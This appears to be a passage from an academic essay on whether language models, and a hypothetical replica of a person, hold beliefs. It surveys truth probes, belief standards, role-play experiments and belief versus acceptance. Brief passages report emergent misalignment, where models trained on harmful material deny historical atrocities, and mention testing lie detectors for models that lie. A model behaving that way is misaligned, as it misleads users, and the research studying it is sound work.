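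Response times would be a poor way to tell whether a language model is repeating a familiar fact or combining two, because a standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token in either case. A model that reasons in writing might write more steps for an inferred answer, but it might also write steps it didn't need.

Ludwig argues that the design of language models poses a problem for representationalists. Models assert that Paris is the capital of France, draw inferences from it and correct people who deny it, yet this information is spread across billions of weights, with no separate item for that fact. Representationalists must, on this argument, either deny that models have anything like beliefs, despite this behaviour, or admit that belief doesn't require separate stored items.

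The argument gives too little reason to conclude that a representation spread across a system is not stored in it. In his 2022 post *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, Schwitzgebel himself allows that a complex distributed process might count as storing a representation if it met certain other conditions. He thinks representationalists must then choose between two options. If they say that a system stores *p* whenever it behaves like a believer in *p*, they are dispositionalists using misleading language. They could instead say exactly how the system must work inside, which gives their theory real content but makes it more likely to be false. Yetman's four conditions for representation, which require a state to carry usable information and help produce robust behaviour, are a version of the second option that doesn't insist on separate sentences. A replica's conversation alone would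 not show whether it meets these conditions.

Applying the representationalist standard in full would require comparing the replica's stored state with Marta's, and nobody knows how to find hers. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves reject the idea that each belief corresponds to a particular area or kind of state in the brain. Researchers studying Marta have to rely on what she says and does, on experiments with other people, and on the assumption that her mind works like theirs. That assumption does not extend to the replica, but researchers can examine and alter its internal states far more freely than Marta's.

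## What has been found inside language models that could count as belief?

Researchers can record every number a language model computes while it processes a sentence. The raw numbers are hard to interpret, so researchers usually train a "probe", a simple, separate program that detects one property from them, such as whether the model treats the sentence as true.

### How a probe works

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, then revises the list in steps called layers. The list for the last word of a sentence can take in information from all the earlier words, so researchers often record that one. They do this for many sentences labelled true or false, then train a probe to predict the labels from the lists alone, without seeing the sentences. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to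 scanning people's brains while they think about a claim and working out from the scans alone who believes it.

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. In an invented example, the list has only two entries and the weights are 2 and −1. A sentence that produces the list (1.5, 0.5) gets a total of 2.5, which converts to a 92% probability of being true. A sentence that produces (−0.5, 1) gets −2, which converts to 12%. If a probe like this works, researchers say the model has a "truth direction", meaning that its lists for true sentences lie further along one line than its lists for false ones.

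Probes can be very accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that distinguished clear truths from clear falsehoods 94% of the time, using a single layer of Llama-3-8B. In a case that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Their probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

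Such results show that a probe can find the information inside a model, but not that the model uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example of someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. This person can forecast prices very well by reversing everything the uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe them, and he keeps buying shares based on his own bad predictions. A probe may likewise extract something from a model's internal state that does not affect what the model does.

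*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports tests in which models predicted the output of a simple random process with a hidden state. In one small model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe could accurately read the correct probabilities for the hidden state. But altering the model's internal activity did not change its predictions accordingly, even when the researchers replaced all of that activity at the point they were studying.

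### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state inside a language model "belief-like". A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | A state that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know | It marks half of all well-known facts as false |
| Coherence | It treats related sentences consistently and also works for combinations of sentences | It marks "the weir is above the pool" as true and "the pool is below the weir" as false |
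| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for every subject | It separates truths from falsehoods about cities but not about plants |
| Use | The model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output | Researchers push "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends an umbrella exactly as before |

Accuracy is hard to apply to the opinions that make a replica interesting, because researchers can check it only on claims whose truth is settled. Herrmann and Levinstein give "humans have free will" as an example of a claim they would have to leave out. A probe for Dennett's replica would therefore have to learn from sentences about geography and chemistry, and then work on sentences about free will. Uniformity matters because if one way of reading the model works on every subject we can check, we have some reason to trust it on the rest.

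Herrmann and Levinstein also considered judging whether a model's beliefs are *reasonable* given its training, which they note is closer to Lewis's principle of charity. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test, but say reasonableness might be better for a model trained on specially chosen text. A replica fine-tuned on one person's writings is such a model. If Marta's columns were wrong about the pool, a replica that learned the mistake from them might still believe it.

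The standards are partly practical. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief require no inner representation. They say that a model that tracked the truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single representation that researchers could find and read.

### Probes that failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two earlier kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model. The first kind, from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, learns from labelled statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on all but one subject and tested them on the remaining one. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, and was 81 to 83% on scientific facts.

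They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on negated scientific facts fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so these probes seem to have responded largely to something other than truth. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

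The other kind of probe, from Collin Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It learns from pairs consisting of a sentence x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and gives each a probability *p*. Training minimises a penalty for each pair:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalises it for giving probabilities close to 0.5. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4, for instance, the total penalty is 0 + 0.4² = 0.16. The idea is that only something like truth should give every pair one probability near 1 and one near 0.

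But a probe can also avoid any penalty by giving 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes nearly did this. At the model's last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average of 0.97 and negated sentences an average of 0.04. Their accuracy ranged from 50%, the lowest possible score, to 57% depending on the training run.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that a probe might pick up instead of truth, including "believed by person X", which is the most worrying one for a replica. If Marta has a firm and consistent opinion about every claim in a set about the river, she believes exactly one sentence in each pair. A probe that detected her opinions would have a penalty of zero, whether or not she was right.

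### Better probes and broader theories

Later research partly explains the trouble with negation. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two directions in language models. One tracks truth in general, and the other tracks truth in a way that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences could easily fail to separate the two.

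The most favourable recent evidence comes from *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026), which tests language models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards. Mendozza and Søgaard applied simple linear probes to the models' main stream of internal activity and to single "attention heads", the components that move information between words. Large models did well on accuracy. Pushing the internal activity along the directions the probes had found reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which is evidence of use. Uniformity was also good, since probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads.

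*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found little exact coherence when it compared models' representations with a formal theory of probability. It recommends studying the departures from the theory rather than treating them as proof that models have no beliefs.

The evidence on whether models use such states is more mixed. *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) reports that a probe could read a "belief axis" while models were assessing a problem, but that pushing the models along this axis left their final solutions unchanged. So a state may guide a model in one task and not in another. A researcher who found a truth direction in Marta's replica would have to test whether it affected the replica's advice about swimming as well as its answers to true-or-false questions.

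Goldstein and Levinstein approach the question from theories of representation, without relying on a truth direction. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have proposed:

- *Information.* Their internal states carry information about the world, as probes show.
- *Causal efficacy.* Their outputs depend on those states.
- *Reasoning.* They reason with those states in ways that common-sense psychology would lead us to expect.
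- *Structure.* The states mirror what they represent. Goldstein and Levinstein cite studies of how models represent colours and directions.
- *Selection.* Training shaped the states in a process somewhat like evolution.

"Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) concludes that language models represent the world, but leaves open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

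Selection is the most problematic of the five conditions for a replica, because fine-tuning rewards it for predicting what Marta would say even when she is wrong. The replica might represent rivers correctly because of its initial training, while the states that fine-tuning added represent only her opinions about rivers.

### Whose belief is the model reading?

Some experiments have looked for the difference between representing a fact and representing what somebody thinks. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The paper attributes this separation to routing over a shared value slot, although one might expect such a model to store "blue" with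 a label marking it as Anna's belief.

Steele and colleagues tested this by running a model on two texts that gave different colours. They copied a small part of the model's internal activity from the second text into its processing of the first, and left everything else unchanged. If the answer switched to the second text's colour, that part held the colour. They found such a part using questions about Anna's belief, but copying it also changed answers about reality, 89 to 95% as much. So the model stored the colour without any label for whose view it was.

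Another part of the model's activity, at the point where the question was asked, distinguished belief from reality. Transplanting that part from one text to another switched the model's answer between what Anna thought and what was true, without carrying over a colour from the first text. The same arrangement appeared in three families of models.

This fits Fodor's view that thoughts are built from reusable parts. To learn what Marta's replica believes, a researcher would need to know which view its answer reflects when a visitor asks whether the pool is safe. The researcher could give it a text in which Marta trusts the water but laboratory tests show that it is polluted, then compare its internal activity during three questions: what Marta thinks, what the tests show, and whether the pool is safe. If a transplant that switches the model from Marta's view to reality also changed its answer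 about whether the pool is safe, that would show the replica had been reporting Marta's view.

This method has limits when applied to a fine-tuned replica. Steele and colleagues used tiny stories with a handful of colours, and their models looked up each answer in the text. A replica's opinions are in its weights, where they may be arranged differently. Steele and colleagues also take no position on whether the states they found are beliefs.

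### Reading a model while it plays Darwin

A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing about DNA. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes to test whether such roles change what a model represents as true. They studied ten historical figures and five general types from the past, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each, they collected 120 false claims the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

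The researchers trained the probes on ordinary true and false statements and set the scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also checked whether the model kept asserting a claim when asked "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and whether it used the claim to answer other questions.

A detailed prompt made the model adopt the character's identity every time, but barely changed what it represented as true. Fine-tuning on 300 answers written in the character's voice had little effect either. Open Character Training, a more thorough method, had a larger effect. It trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues tested a model with "emergent misalignment", in which training on narrow harmful material, such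 as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Its false claims were different and included denials of historical atrocities.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score of the false claims | Stood by them when challenged | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful material (emergent misalignment) | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

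When challenged on claims that were true and that the character would have accepted, the model fine-tuned on 300 answers stood by them 65% of the time, so it wasn't giving way to every challenge. It also often withdrew a false claim, such as Darwin's belief in the aether, while still speaking as the character.

Sturgeon and colleagues then trained a probe to separate the false claims a character would accept from the false claims it would reject. The probe's direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model thus seems to represent "Darwin would accept this" separately from "this is true", as we would expect if it were only predicting what Darwin would say.

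A replica of Marta made with a prompt or a few hundred answers might therefore sound just like her while the model still represented some of her opinions as false. Deeper training could make the model represent them as closer to true, much as happened with invented facts in Slocum and colleagues' models. But we could not tell how deep the change went from how convincing the replica sounded.

The experiment is less relevant to Marta for two reasons. First, every claim in it was a known falsehood that conflicted with what the model had learned from other text. Marta's opinion of the pool conflicts with very little, so the model may have had no view of its own to overcome. Second, Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may respond to how plausible or likely a sentence is, and an outdated scientific theory can sound plausible.

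### When the truth direction turns round

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They trained probes on Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions with factual answers. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, it began to represent false answers the way it had represented true ones.

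Those probes may have detected only which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included "opposite day" examples in the training to find a direction that stayed the same when the instructions were reversed. They then replayed one conversation in which a chatbot comes to claim that it is conscious, and another in which it praises the power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new direction still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but for questions about the conversation's topic it reversed, so that false answers were classified as true.

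When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the readings switched each time the speaker changed. They changed much less after the model had apparently written a science fiction story about similar events. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes fit role play better than a change in what the model believes.

It is unclear why these changes were so much larger than those Sturgeon and colleagues found with prompts. One difference is that Lampinen and colleagues read the model's activity while it processed its own "yes" or "no", whereas Sturgeon and colleagues mainly read it after a claim in the user's message. But Sturgeon and colleagues' results were similar when they put the claims in the model's own turn, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Another difference is that in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the model argued for the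 same claims they tested.

So a high truth score for "the pool is safe" in Marta's replica may only reflect whose part the model is playing. A researcher could check by having the same model alternate between Marta and a critic who thinks the river is deadly. If the score rose for Marta and fell for the critic, it would not be good evidence of a lasting belief about the water.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. An answer given in another role counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. This definition is useful for testing lie detectors, but it assumes that the assistant's view is the model's real view. Someone who thinks the model and Marta's prompt together form a separate believer would reject that assumption, since they would not expect that believer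 to share the assistant's opinions.

### Can probes tell belief from acceptance?

Friedman and Duede argue that methods like these are too fragile to establish that a model has beliefs unless researchers connect the results to the model's behaviour. One problem is that a probe tests only for the concepts researchers choose. In the Othello research, probes for "black" and "white" squares gave very different results from probes for "mine" and "yours". A researcher who probed Marta's replica only for "the pool is safe" might miss that the model was using "Marta would call it safe".

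Their main objection is that probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled enough to act on, even if one doesn't believe it. What a person accepts can change with the practical stakes, whereas belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. Suppose Marta isn't sure whether an old rope swing is sound. She treats it as broken when she is with her grandchildren but uses it when she is alone. An accepted claim can guide behaviour, fit with other claims and appear in many subjects, so it could pass most of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests.

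A replica told to answer as Marta may accept her opinions in this sense for the length of a conversation. To find out whether it only accepts them, a researcher would have to change the stakes without changing the evidence. The visitor could first ask about a quick dip, and then say that a school is relying on the answer to bring forty children. If the replica had confidently said that the pool was safe for anyone and now refused to say so, it may only have accepted the claim before. But a believer might also want to be more certain before risking forty lives, so the researcher would need to know how Marta herself would respond.

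This objection is strong against relying on probes alone, but it is not a reason to give up on them. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine such tools with behavioural tests. Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment shows what the combination can add. Their fine-tuned models defended about 7% of the false claims with truth scores one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those with scores one standard deviation above. The link is weak, but it gives some reason to think that the probe measured something relevant to how firmly the model held a claim.

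### A log of a replica's thoughts

Chalmers has proposed a much more ambitious goal, "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of an AI system's relevant propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence. If the visitor told Marta's replica about a storm, the log might contain "believes that it rained last night, 95%", "believes that the pool is unsafe today, 90%" and "wants the visitor to stay out of the water". A replica that was only predicting Marta would give the visitor the same advice, but its log might contain "believes that Marta would advise against swimming, 90%" and "wants to give her answer".

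The probes described here fall far short of such a logger. They score sentences that a researcher has chosen, while a logger would have to identify the propositions that matter without being given them. It would also have to distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, imagining it or attributing it to someone else, and existing methods are weakest at this.

A more modest step would be to compare a replica with a living person. Sturgeon and colleagues come close to comparing a replica's internal states with the beliefs of the person it imitates, but a language model wrote their list of what Darwin would have believed. Researchers could ask Marta herself how confident she is of a few hundred claims about the river, including some on which she disagrees with other local swimmers. They would then probe the model before and after training it on her columns, and check whether the truth scores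 had moved towards her answers. As a control, they would train a second copy on another swimmer's writings.

The most informative claims would be those Marta and the other swimmer disagree about. If both copies moved the same way on those claims, the training probably taught them about rivers or columnists in general. If each moved towards its own original, the researchers could reverse the change in the relevant states and see whether the replica stopped recommending the pool, changed its plans for a swimming lesson, and still correctly reported what Marta thinks. A replica that changed its advice but not its report of her opinion would be representing its own view of the water separately from hers, and using its own view to advise the visitor.
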